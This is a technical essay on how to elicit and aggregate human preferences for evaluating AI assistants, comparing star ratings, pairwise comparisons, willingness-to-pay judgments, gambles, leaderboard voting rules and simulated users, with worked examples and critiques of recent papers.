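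The researchers split the workers into groups of 20 and 19, then used the answers of a few people from the group of 20 to predict the distribution of answers in the group of 19. The simple method pulled the distribution of those few answers towards a typical distribution. The more sophisticated method was a neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related to those of the group of 19.

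To match the simple method's accuracy, the network needed about 54% fewer people with 11-point answers, about 44% fewer with five-point answers, and almost no fewer with binary answers (17 people instead of 18). To estimate the share of people who answer 2 or lower, the simple method counts how many of its few respondents did so and ignores everything else about their answers. The network can learn that one respondent is harsh, so that a mildly negative answer from them predicts positive answers from others. A binary answer contains much less of this information.

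Kagrecha and colleagues derived the five-point and binary answers by grouping the 11-point answers into fewer levels, rather than collecting them separately. They assigned neutral answers at random to one side of the binary scale. People who see only two buttons may behave differently. The percentages also leave out the answers from both groups that are needed to train the network. In the paper's own calculation for 10,000 questions on a five-point scale, for a related prediction task, a 29% reduction in people becomes a 20% reduction in total answers once training is included.

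The network learns to predict other people's reports, so it can save an evaluator money on a survey, but it does not correct for the reporting function.

Kagrecha and colleagues point out that chatbot developers often ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another, but then train only on which response they preferred. This discards the information about strength of preference that the developers paid to collect.

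### Learning from ratings and comparisons together

That information can be used by fitting thresholds to the strength labels, as the ordinal reward models described earlier do, or by combining comparisons with ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected comparisons of responses that already had ratings, to test the two formats on matched data. Their most accurate reward model learned from both. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, and ranked first among more than 140 models at the time. This is evidence that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information, though the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model predicts strength of preference.

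Comparisons give the least information about the size of a preference when one response is much better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it takes about 19 comparisons to distinguish a reward gap of 1 from a gap of 0 by two standard errors. Distinguishing a gap of 6 from a gap of 5 takes about 1,500, because people choose the better response more than 99% of the time in both cases.

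Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use ratings to avoid this problem. They start from direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model. In one of their methods, each comparison comes with a rating gap $g$, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. If $d$ is the reward gap implied by the chatbot's current behaviour, training minimises the sum over all comparisons of

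$$\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \frac{(g - d)^2}{2V}$$

The left-hand term is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the choice, and the right-hand term penalises a gap of the wrong size. $V$ is the assumed variance of the error in the rating gaps, so a developer who trusts the ratings sets it low.

Viano and colleagues prove that when rating gaps are accurate, the error bound no longer includes a term that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The benefit shrinks as the ratings get worse. They tested their methods on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two standard benchmarks. This method and a close relative had the highest average win rates against the models' original versions, ahead of methods that used only comparisons and one that used only ratings. Language models judge both benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that people valued the answers more. The paper's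 example of reliable ratings is a dataset rated by GPT-4, and human ratings are likely to be less consistent. Treating $g$ as a reward gap also assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, learn from ratings alone and avoid the assumption of equal steps. Their method, R4, trains simulated robots. A person watches one clip of a robot's movement at a time and puts it in a class such as bad, neutral or good. Training repeatedly draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions and reduces the squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's classes. For example, if three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

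$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no noise, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put the clips in the person's order. Unlike an earlier rating method, R4 therefore doesn't force all the clips in a class towards the same reward. But it also doesn't learn from the person how much better a good clip is than a neutral one.

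R4 learned significantly faster than the earlier rating method and three comparison methods on three of six simulated control tasks, and reached a higher final reward on four. Every method received the same number of answers, although a person would have to watch twice as many clips to give comparisons as to give ratings. However, the simulated ratings came directly from the task's true reward, without noise, so they lacked most of what makes ratings hard to use.

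Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Robots trained on R4's rewards did better than those trained with the earlier rating method. Participants rated their workload at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they found rating easy. But the study can't show whether rating is easier than comparing, because nobody in it gave comparisons.

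Other evidence conflicts on whether rating or comparing takes more effort. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found rating less demanding, while Villemaud and colleagues cite research that found the opposite. The answer may depend on the material, since holding two robot clips in memory is harder than glancing between two short texts. An evaluator can settle the question for a particular product by timing a few dozen users on each format and counting how many give up.

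### What comparisons lose

Suppose 60% of users prefer assistant X to assistant Y by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer Y to X by 10 units. If everyone picks the assistant they prefer, X wins the vote by 60 to 40. But if one user's unit is worth as much as another's, Y has the higher mean utility, by

$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$$

Inconsistent choices can sometimes correct this. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these utilities as the rewards, X's supporters pick it only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak. X then gets 44% of the votes, and Y wins. But if X's supporters make up 70% of users, X gets 51% of the votes and wins, although Y's mean utility is still 2.3 higher.

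Stars may do better, because a user who hates X can give it one star. Suppose X's supporters value X at 1 and Y at 0, while Y's supporters value X at −5 and Y at 5. In the original 60/40 case, with the invented user's thresholds, Y averages 3.80 stars and X averages 2.76. If Y's supporters instead value X at 3 and Y at 13, the gap is the same, but they give both assistants about five stars, and X leads by 4.33 to 3.80. Star ratings therefore reflect a strong preference around the middle of the scale, but not when both values fall near the same end.

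Strength-of-preference questions have a similar limit, because the label "significantly better" covers every preference from fairly strong to overwhelming. If the 60% of users who prefer X say it is slightly better, which counts as 1, and the 40% who prefer Y say it is significantly better, which counts as 3, Y correctly wins by 1.2 to 0.6. But if only 20% of users preferred Y, X would win by 0.8 to 0.6, even though Y's mean utility would be 1.2 higher.

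*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how this can affect a chatbot. A company asks customers for feedback on a college-admissions assistant. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the money.

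They also work out what a developer gets from fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from people who want different things. If every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted rewards put the options in the order of their Borda counts. An option's Borda count is the average chance that it beats another option:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of options. (An option's match against itself counts as a half-chance, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Borda count is an old voting rule, and one known weakness is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

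Another weakness is that the order of two options can depend on which others are available. Suppose 60% of users prefer X to Y and the rest prefer Y, so X ranks first. Y's developer then enters Z, a slightly worse version of Y. The 60% rank the three options X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, or 70% overall. Y now ranks first, even though no user's preference between X and Y has changed.

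Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted rewards rank options by mean utility if people's utilities for each option vary around that option's mean in the same way, and independently of their utilities for the others. This might be roughly true of two general-purpose recipe collections. It fails when one option divides people more than another, as with a recipe that delights most users but is dangerous for those with a peanut allergy.

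Their remedy is to look for such cases with a reward model that learns a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tried it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The responses explained 53% of the variation in learned utility, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. An evaluator could use a model like this to find the responses that divide users and ask about strength of preference only for those.

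### How wrong a leaderboard can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The paper puts each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which utility differences are multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, a user choosing between options with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

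If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users there are, as long as the number of options is large. At $\beta = 5$ this is 2.53.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose 20% of users value assistant A at 1 and every other assistant at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. A's mean utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times each rival's 0.08. A's supporters choose it 99.3% of the time, and the other users, who barely care, choose it 38% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons with each rival. The rivals also split 50–50 among themselves, so the comparisons almost completely fail to distinguish A from the others. If A's supporters made up 19% of users instead, A would narrowly lose to every rival and come last,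 although its mean utility would still be more than twice theirs.

Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and choose the response they prefer. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the choices, so it has the same worst cases as Borda count. At $\beta = 5$, Borda's distortion is more than 2.53 and at most about 6.4, the square of 2.53. In the worst case, the top-ranked model therefore gives the average user somewhere between about 16% and 40% of the utility that another listed model would.

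The upper limit applies when the leaderboard draws the two models in each comparison independently. If some pairings are much more common than others, the distortion can grow without limit. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These bounds describe worst cases, and nobody has measured how much a real leaderboard differs from a ranking by mean utility. If most visitors want similar things from a chatbot, the order may be about right. But the bounds mean that collecting more votes can't rule out a large error. Leaderboard operators could publish separate results for different kinds of user and task, which would make it easy to spot, for example, a model that came last overall but first among nurses.

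A different voting rule, Maximal Lotteries, can also reduce the worst case. It selects a random mixture of models that no other model would beat more than half the time. At $\beta = 5$, its distortion matches the lower limit of 2.53, which means it can still lose 60% of the achievable utility. A mixture is also awkward for anyone who has to choose one model.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) suggests a partial remedy that uses the same comparison data. It shows that the standard Bradley-Terry fit gives less weight to people whose choices are very predictable, who in this model are the people who care most. Its alternative is to choose the utility function that agrees with the most individual choices, counting each wrong prediction as one error, however wrong it is.

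Following the majority on each pair ranks options correctly by mean utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an option more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The option with the higher mean utility then also wins the majority of choices. Many standard economic models of varied tastes satisfy this condition.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator by simulating 200 people using a language model and real people's answers to a long survey. The simulated people compared 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The standard fit disagreed with the population's mean utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The simulated tastes weren't exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But the mean utilities came from a model fitted to the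 simulated choices, and real users may differ from each other in more extreme ways.

The sign estimator doesn't solve the problem with X and Y. It ranks X first whether everyone picks the assistant they prefer, which gives X 60% of the votes, or the votes are noisy and X gets 51%. With only two options, the standard fit and the sign estimator always agree, because both rank the more frequent winner first. The sign estimator helps when there are many options and one utility function has to fit all the comparisons at once. It can't help a minority with much more at stake than the majority, such as users with a nut allergy, because their preferences make the distribution asymmetric.

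It may also need more data. The paper proves an error bound that shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas halving the error of a typical average takes only four times as much data.

### Matching the format to the question

An evaluator can use more than one format. For the cooking assistants, the evaluator could ask every user for a thumbs up or down, ask a random few to rate the dinner in more detail, and ask a smaller group to try both assistants and say how strongly they prefer one. The table shows which format suits each question.

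| What the evaluator wants to know | Format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent fail? | Thumb, with a follow-up question after a thumb down | The thumb alone doesn't show how bad the failure was |
| Is the agent good enough to release? | Stars, or a thumb with a demanding question | Users have different thresholds |
| Which of two similar agents do most users prefer? | Comparison | It ignores how much the minority cares |
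| What is the exact order of many items? | Comparisons, concentrated on close pairs | Near-ties take a very large number of answers |
| How would the whole population answer? | Five or more levels, with a learned method of combining answers | It needs many answers from the same people |
| Which agent has the higher mean utility when users disagree? | Stars and strength of preference, broken down by type of user | Neither captures preferences beyond the ends of the scale |
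| How much better is one agent than the other? | Strength of preference, plus exact judgments from a sample | The labels don't show how large the steps are |

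## How much exact preference data can be collected

Exact preference data put a number on how much a user prefers one answer to another, for example the most the user would pay to get the better one. A label such as "significantly better" doesn't give the size of the difference. Exact judgments take more effort than a thumbs-up or a star rating, so an evaluator will usually have them for only a small share of cases. Each way of collecting them also has its own errors.

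### What comparisons can't identify

Whitfill and Slocum prove their impossibility theorem with two language models that differ on just two prompts. Suppose model M gives the better answer to a medical question and model N gives the better answer to a question about wine. Anna and Ben agree on both judgments, so their comparisons of the answers are identical. But Anna cares more about the medical question and prefers M overall, while Ben cares more about the wine question and prefers N. An algorithm given only these comparisons has to pick the same model for both of them, and it will be wrong for one. More comparisons wouldn't help if Anna and Ben agreed on those too.

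The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If Anna chose directly between M and N, her choice would also be ordinal, but it would show which model she prefers. But real models differ on far more than two prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum think it might take someone weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

The amounts a person would pay for one answer over another can be compared across prompts. If Anna would pay $5 to get model M's medical answer instead of model N's, and $1 to get N's wine answer instead of M's, then M is worth $4 more to her across these two prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm can always find the preferred model if it has a payment for every prompt and every pair of answers, assuming that utility is linear in money.

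### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum showed labelers two answers to a prompt. The labelers ranked the better answer first and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made over 25,000 of these judgments.

The labelers reported anecdotally that the payment question made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10% longer. They earned about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes two minutes, it costs $0.50 and the payment question adds 3 to 5 cents, so the whole dataset would cost about $13,500. That is cheap, but the labelers were judging answers to other people's questions, and they may be willing to pay a different amount for an answer than the person who asked.

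They also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say. They agreed about 67% of the time on a separate set of shared examples. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data, so nobody can check those payments against another labeler's judgment.

Some of the numbers are relative values rather than amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it, and they included these answers in the dataset. To put labelers on a common scale, they propose dividing each person's values by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how freely people name large sums. Doing the same with users would also remove real differences in what is at stake. Someone with a nut allergy may name some very large sums because a bad recipe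 could kill them, and the division would shrink those sums to the same scale as everyone else's.

The two examples in the paper look sensible. A labeler gave 6.34 to a proper answer about data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 to a slightly more informative definition of the nuclear family. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the values are more peaked than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. I don't think this is evidence against it, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers and doesn't restrict how the differences vary from one pair to the next.

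They then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices, and compared how well each predicted held-out payments. The model trained on payments had 56% less squared error, but it had an advantage because only it had learned to predict payments. Squared error also depends on the scale of the predictions. Suppose the predictions of the model trained on choices vary as much as the payments do and have a correlation of 0.3 with them. Shrinking every prediction to 30% of its size would cut the squared error by 35% without adding any information about preferences. Comparing correlations would have been fairer.

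### Training on payments

Whitfill and Slocum adapted direct preference optimisation to use payments. Their version minimises the sum of $(d-w)^2$ over all pairs, where $d$ is the reward gap implied by the chatbot's behaviour and $w$ is the payment. They compared it with the ordinary version in three experiments.

The first experiment used pairs of imaginary chatbots that differed on only three prompts. Labelers chose between the answers to each prompt, stated a payment, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the payment method picked the preferred chatbot 90% of the time and the ordinary method 83%. The two methods disagreed on 48 trials, where the payment method was right 92% of the time and the ordinary method 33%. Those two percentages add up to more than 100% because ties count as correct for both methods. They imply 12 ties, and in the other 36 trials the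 payment method was right 32 times.

This is the paper's best evidence because it compares the payments with a different judgment by the same person. But labelers may simply have added up the amounts they had just entered. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several setups and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller than reported.

In the second experiment, a reward model simulated the user. The payment method learned from the exact difference in reward between two responses, while the ordinary method learned only from which response had the higher reward. The payment method achieved 50% higher mean reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary method did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if developers could afford only a tenth as many payments as ordinary comparisons.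 The step counts support this conclusion only down to about a seventh as many, and only if the payments contain no error.

The third experiment used the real payments, and the results were much weaker. The payment method ranked the preferred answer higher in 51.6% of held-out pairs and the ordinary method in 51.1% (guessing would give 50%). Weighting each pair by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots with GPT-4, the payment method won 5.9% of the time and the ordinary method 3.8%. The results depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. With other values, the payment method's unweighted accuracy was 65% or 34%.

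### Payments that nobody makes

The labelers never paid any money. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so people typically overstated by about a third, but some of the 83 ratios were far higher.

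*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) finds that the bias is larger for higher-valued products, which can change the order of two agents. The order wouldn't change if everyone overstated every amount by a third. But suppose one assistant fixes a problem worth $4 to a user and another makes five improvements worth $1 each. If the user doubles large amounts and overstates small ones by 20%, the first assistant appears to be worth $8 and the second $6, although the second is worth more.

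Marketing researchers often try to avoid the bias by inferring what people would pay indirectly, for example from their choices between products with different features and prices. But across 115 estimates, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated payments by more than direct questions did. An evaluator may therefore do better to ask directly. The question still needs careful wording, because people's answers can shift towards a number they have just seen.

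It is reasonable to assume that utility is linear in money for small sums from one person. For example, if a user has $2,000 a month to spend and their utility is the logarithm of what is left, giving up $5 lowers their utility 5.005 times as much as giving up $1, which is close to the factor of 5 that linearity predicts. Giving up $1,000 lowers it 1,386 times as much, rather than 1,000 times. The assumption is therefore less accurate for valuing the avoidance of serious food poisoning than for valuing a slightly better soup.

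Payments are also worse for averaging over users. Someone with $8,000 a month and the same tastes would pay about four times as much for the same small improvement, so an evaluator who averages payments would give that person's dinners about four times the weight.

### Choices with real consequences

Economists can give people a reason to say truthfully how much an item is worth to them. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a user names the most they would pay and a computer draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the named amount, the user buys at that price. A user who values an upgrade at $3 does best to say $3, because saying $5 could make them pay $4 for it, and saying $2 could make them miss the chance to buy it at $2.50.

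The procedure is awkward for chatbot answers, because a user who has read both answers already has the better one. An evaluator could sell something the user doesn't have yet, such as a month with assistant A instead of assistant B. Participants need money to spend, but the evaluator can ask each of them 20 questions and act on the response to only one, chosen at random. If each participant gets $5, each judgment costs 25 cents. People may spend money they have just received more freely than their own, and some misunderstand the rules.

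A simpler option is to offer each user a randomly chosen price and see whether they buy. A price works like a rating threshold whose position the evaluator knows. If 80% of users would pay at least $1, 50% at least $2, 25% at least $3, 10% at least $4 and nobody $5, the average value is between $1.65 and $2.65. Each user answers one easy question, though users who discover that others got a lower price may be annoyed.

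Ordinary behaviour can also reveal preferences with almost no extra effort. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) used data from 16 students who answered questions with Google. Moving a student's clicked results to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%, according to outside assessors' relevance judgments. But clicks show only which results a student preferred, not by how much.

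### Gambles

As described earlier, an evaluator can measure the size of a preference without using money by asking the user to choose between a decent dinner and a gamble on an excellent or ruined one. If the evaluator starts with a 50% chance of the excellent dinner and halves the remaining range after each answer, five questions locate the point of indifference to within about 3 percentage points. At 20 seconds a question, that takes less than two minutes per dinner. Whitfill and Slocum mention gambles only as future work.

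The main problem is that people tend to give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, contrary to what the theory assumes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people treat a 90% chance roughly as if it were 71%. A user who is indifferent at 90% would therefore value the decent dinner at 0.71 rather than 0.9, and the step from ruined to decent would be about 2.5 times the step from decent to excellent, instead of nine times. An evaluator can estimate this distortion with extra questions, but it varies between people.

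Real stakes would help here too. An evaluator can easily hold a real lottery between two recipes, but should not hold one that could give someone food poisoning, so the most serious outcomes will remain hypothetical.

### Judgments after use

Payments and gambles measure what users believe an answer is worth when they respond, so the results don't account for mistakes users haven't noticed yet. The evaluator can correct for this by asking the same question the next day, when a user who asked for a recipe, for example, has tried it and knows what was wrong with it.

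Asking the question takes no longer than before. Most of the added cost would come from having an expert check the recipe, which at $30 an hour and ten minutes per recipe adds $5 to each judgment. Some users also won't reply the next day, and those who do may be mostly people with complaints. Users can also misjudge a recipe in hindsight, for example by blaming it for a sauce that burned while they were on the phone.

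A star rating given the next day is based on more information than one given the same evening, but the steps between stars may be just as unequal. To measure preferences in a consistent unit, the evaluator therefore needs to combine the delay with a payment or a gamble.

### How many judgments people will give

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives an idea of how much preference data a large company can collect. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects such as universal basic income. For each prompt, they ranked four chatbot answers and then rated six criteria, such as citing evidence from real trials, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

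That is at most about 20,000 combinations of person and prompt, fewer than the 25,000 payments from five labelers. For an evaluator who wants to know about users in general, the larger group is far more useful. Suppose the average value that a person places on an improvement varies between people with a standard deviation of $1, and each person's judgments vary around their own average by $2. The standard error of the overall mean, with $n$ people giving $m$ judgments each, is

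$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{4}{nm}}$$

With five people and 5,000 judgments each, it is $0.45. With 1,000 people and 20 judgments each, it is $0.03. With 100 people and 20 judgments each, it is $0.11, even though they make only 2,000 judgments in total, compared with the five labelers' 25,000. Whitfill and Slocum have a partial defence, because they are trying to measure the developer's preference rather than an average over users. Five labelers could be enough if they shared the developer's priorities.

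The CoVal ratings are finer than star ratings, but they aren't exact. A 10 means that a participant cares a lot, but the scale doesn't define how much more that is than a 5. Hitzig and colleagues combine the ratings into a score by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater.

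In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scored answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores also put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking. People's choices were more predictable when the gap in scores was larger. But these checks all use rankings, so they can't show whether a gap twice as large means twice the difference in value.

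Participants in these studies knew they were taking part in research, and ordinary users are less patient. Only 16.7% of the Alexa conversations described earlier received even a star rating. An evaluator who puts a payment question inside a product should probably plan for one answer per user, from a minority of users. Even a few hundred such answers can help correct a much larger set of ratings.

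### Asking somebody else

If users won't answer, an evaluator could pay other people to judge on their behalf. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested this with films. Sixteen users each rated and reviewed 15 films they had seen, then rated films suggested by six simple recommenders. Nineteen assessors read the users' reviews and guessed how the users had rated the suggested films, with three assessors for each user.

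Everyone received $20 for about two hours' work. This comes to about $0.44 for each of the 870 usable guesses and $1.13 for each of the 284 usable ratings from users, although both groups also did other tasks in that time.

The guesses matched the user's rating exactly 32.9% of the time and came within one star 77.8% of the time. Lu and colleagues call this moderate accuracy, which seems generous given the ratings they report. Guessing four stars for every film would have been exactly right 31.4% of the time and within one star 72.9% of the time. The guesses had a root-mean-square error of 1.24 stars, while predicting the users' average rating for every film would have given 1.16.

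The assessors did better at comparing recommenders, because averaging partly cancels errors. The rankings from assessors had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.9 with the rankings from users, depending on the measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For rankings based on the users' earlier ratings, the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.5. The test was fairly easy, since one of the six recommenders picked films at random.

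Outside assessors are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for finding out what one user wants. But Lu and colleagues compared the assessors' guesses with star ratings, so the study doesn't show whether an assessor could say how much a better film was worth to someone else.

### Games with a hidden score

All of these methods estimate utility from what people say or do. An evaluator can also build a test in which the utility is known from the start. One proposal, from an online discussion of AI alignment, uses video games. Researchers would record beginners trying to maximize their score. The agent would see what the players saw and did, but not their scores, and would then play in their place without seeing its own score. The evaluator, who knows the score, could directly measure how well the agent had worked out what the players wanted.

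The players have to be beginners so that copying them isn't enough to play well. An agent that has learned the aim can play better than they do. An agent that pursues something merely correlated with the score, such as collecting coins, will lose points when doing so doesn't raise the score.

In a harder version from the same discussion, the agent is a second player alongside a program trained to imitate a human, and it tries to raise the human's score. This is closer to what an assistant does, since the agent has to learn during the game what the human's preferences are.

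Another participant replied that much of this already exists. Researchers have published recordings of people playing Atari games, and many papers test whether a program can recover a hidden score from demonstrations, though the demonstrator is often another program. The field lacks a single standard test, perhaps because many researchers have moved on to comparisons and language models. A more basic objection was that advanced AI systems probably won't have trouble learning what people value, so testing that ability may not address the main risk.

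### Simulated users

Simulated users let an evaluator control the feedback as well as the utility. Shivaswamy and Joachims fitted a utility function to the film ratings of about 3,000 MovieLens users. Their program recommended a film, and the simulated user replied with one rated a level higher. For films the real user had never rated, the simulation rounded the fitted utility to the nearest allowed rating. Films with fitted utilities of 3.6 and 4.4 would both get a four, so the simulated user could never report that one was better. They scored the program by its regret, the average gap in unrounded utility between the film it recommended and the best one available.

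They prove a limit on this regret after $T$ rounds:

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{\bar{\xi}}{\alpha} + \frac{2R\lVert w \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that each reply should deliver, and $\bar{\xi}$ is the average amount by which replies fall short of that. $R$ limits the size of the film features, and $\lVert w \rVert$ limits the size of the user's utility weights. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the right term. The left term shrinks only if the feedback improves, so errors from rounding can remain however long the program learns.

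This set-up can show how much a learner loses to rounding. It can't test whether stars measure utility, because the "true" utility came from fitting star ratings, which already treats the steps between stars as equal.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around other kinds of error. Its simulated teachers compare short clips of a robot's movements, and the evaluator knows the true reward for each clip. One teacher makes no errors. Others flip 10% of their answers, choose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or call close pairs equal. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a step ten before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the last one.

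Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers because testing many algorithms on real people would be too slow, and because nobody knows a real person's reward function. They measured the true reward each trained robot earned as a share of the reward earned by a robot trained directly on it. Both algorithms they tested often did poorly when teachers gave wrong answers. Skipping comparisons and declaring ties did much less harm, and on a difficult walking task even worked better than perfect answers.

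Later researchers kept using these teachers. In *RIME* (2024), the teacher that can declare ties does so when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 10% of the robot's current average reward for a clip of that length. As the robot improves, the teacher therefore ignores increasingly large differences, a bit like a user who stops noticing small improvements in an excellent assistant.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2025) simulates chatbot users with ten existing reward models. Each user's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the ten models' scores, with weights that differ between users. The benchmark has 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each, and tests whether a system can use feedback from many past users to serve a new user who has given little. Most simulated users shared the same favourite answer on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead simulated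 users by giving a reward model short descriptions of people, that figure was close to 90%.

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave like real people. Disagreement between reward models is a convenient source of variety, but the models may share biases, such as rating confident answers too highly. A chatbot could then score well with every simulated user but still give answers that real users dislike.

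The choice of errors matters even more when an evaluator tests a method of ranking agents. Flipping 10% of answers at random turns a 60% win rate into 58%, which narrows the winner's lead but can't reverse it. Thresholds can reverse the order, as they did for the steady and uneven cooking assistants A and B. A ranking method could therefore pass a test with random mistakes and fail with users who rate on a five-star scale.

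An evaluator can guard against this by simulating users with a range of thresholds, noise levels and response rates, and keeping only the combinations that reproduce the real ratings. The ranking is unreliable if the worse agent scores higher under any of these combinations. Even if the better agent always scores higher, real users might make errors that the evaluator didn't simulate.

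## Estimating an agent's true score from many ratings and a few exact judgments

A few hundred exact judgments can correct an average based on thousands of ratings. One source of error is that users don't pick at random which dinners to rate. Suppose 70% of an assistant's dinners deserve five stars and 30% deserve two, so the true average is 4.10. If users rate 10% of the good dinners and 4% of the poor ones, 1,000 dinners produce 70 five-star ratings and 12 two-star ratings, which average 4.56.

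### Weighting by the chance of a rating

If the evaluator knows these chances, the correction is easy. A poor dinner has a 4% chance of getting a rating, so each two-star rating stands for 25 dinners. Each five-star rating stands for 10. The 12 and 70 ratings then represent 300 poor dinners and 700 good ones, and the average is 4.10 again. In general, with $M$ dinners, ratings $r_i$ and chances $p_i$, the estimate is

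$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i \text{ rated}} \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Survey statisticians have long used this inverse weighting, and Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied it to recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings in a MovieLens film dataset, so that they knew every rating, and then revealed about 5% of them. Below four stars, each one-star drop made a rating a quarter as likely to be revealed. One artificial recommender predicted five stars for some one-star films, and another predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. Across all the ratings, the first had a mean absolute error of 0.102 stars and the second 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first recommender appeared better, because hardly any of the one-star ratings were revealed. With inverse weighting,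 the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true values.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the chances in that test because they had set them. With real users, the evaluator has to estimate them. One way is to ask for ratings of a small random sample of dinners and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{rated}) \, P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}$$

Two-star ratings make up 14.6% of the ratings received, users rate 8.2% of all dinners, and two-star dinners make up 30% of the random sample, so the formula gives a 4% chance that a two-star dinner gets rated. But an evaluator who only wants the average rating can take it directly from the random sample. The weights make two-star ratings count for 30% of the total, as they do in the sample, so the corrected average always equals the sample's average, and the thousands of ordinary ratings don't affect it.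 The ordinary ratings are more useful for tasks that need more data than the sample provides, such as training a recommender. On song ratings from Yahoo, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the chances from about 2,700 random ratings, and weighting cut a recommender's mean squared error on other random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

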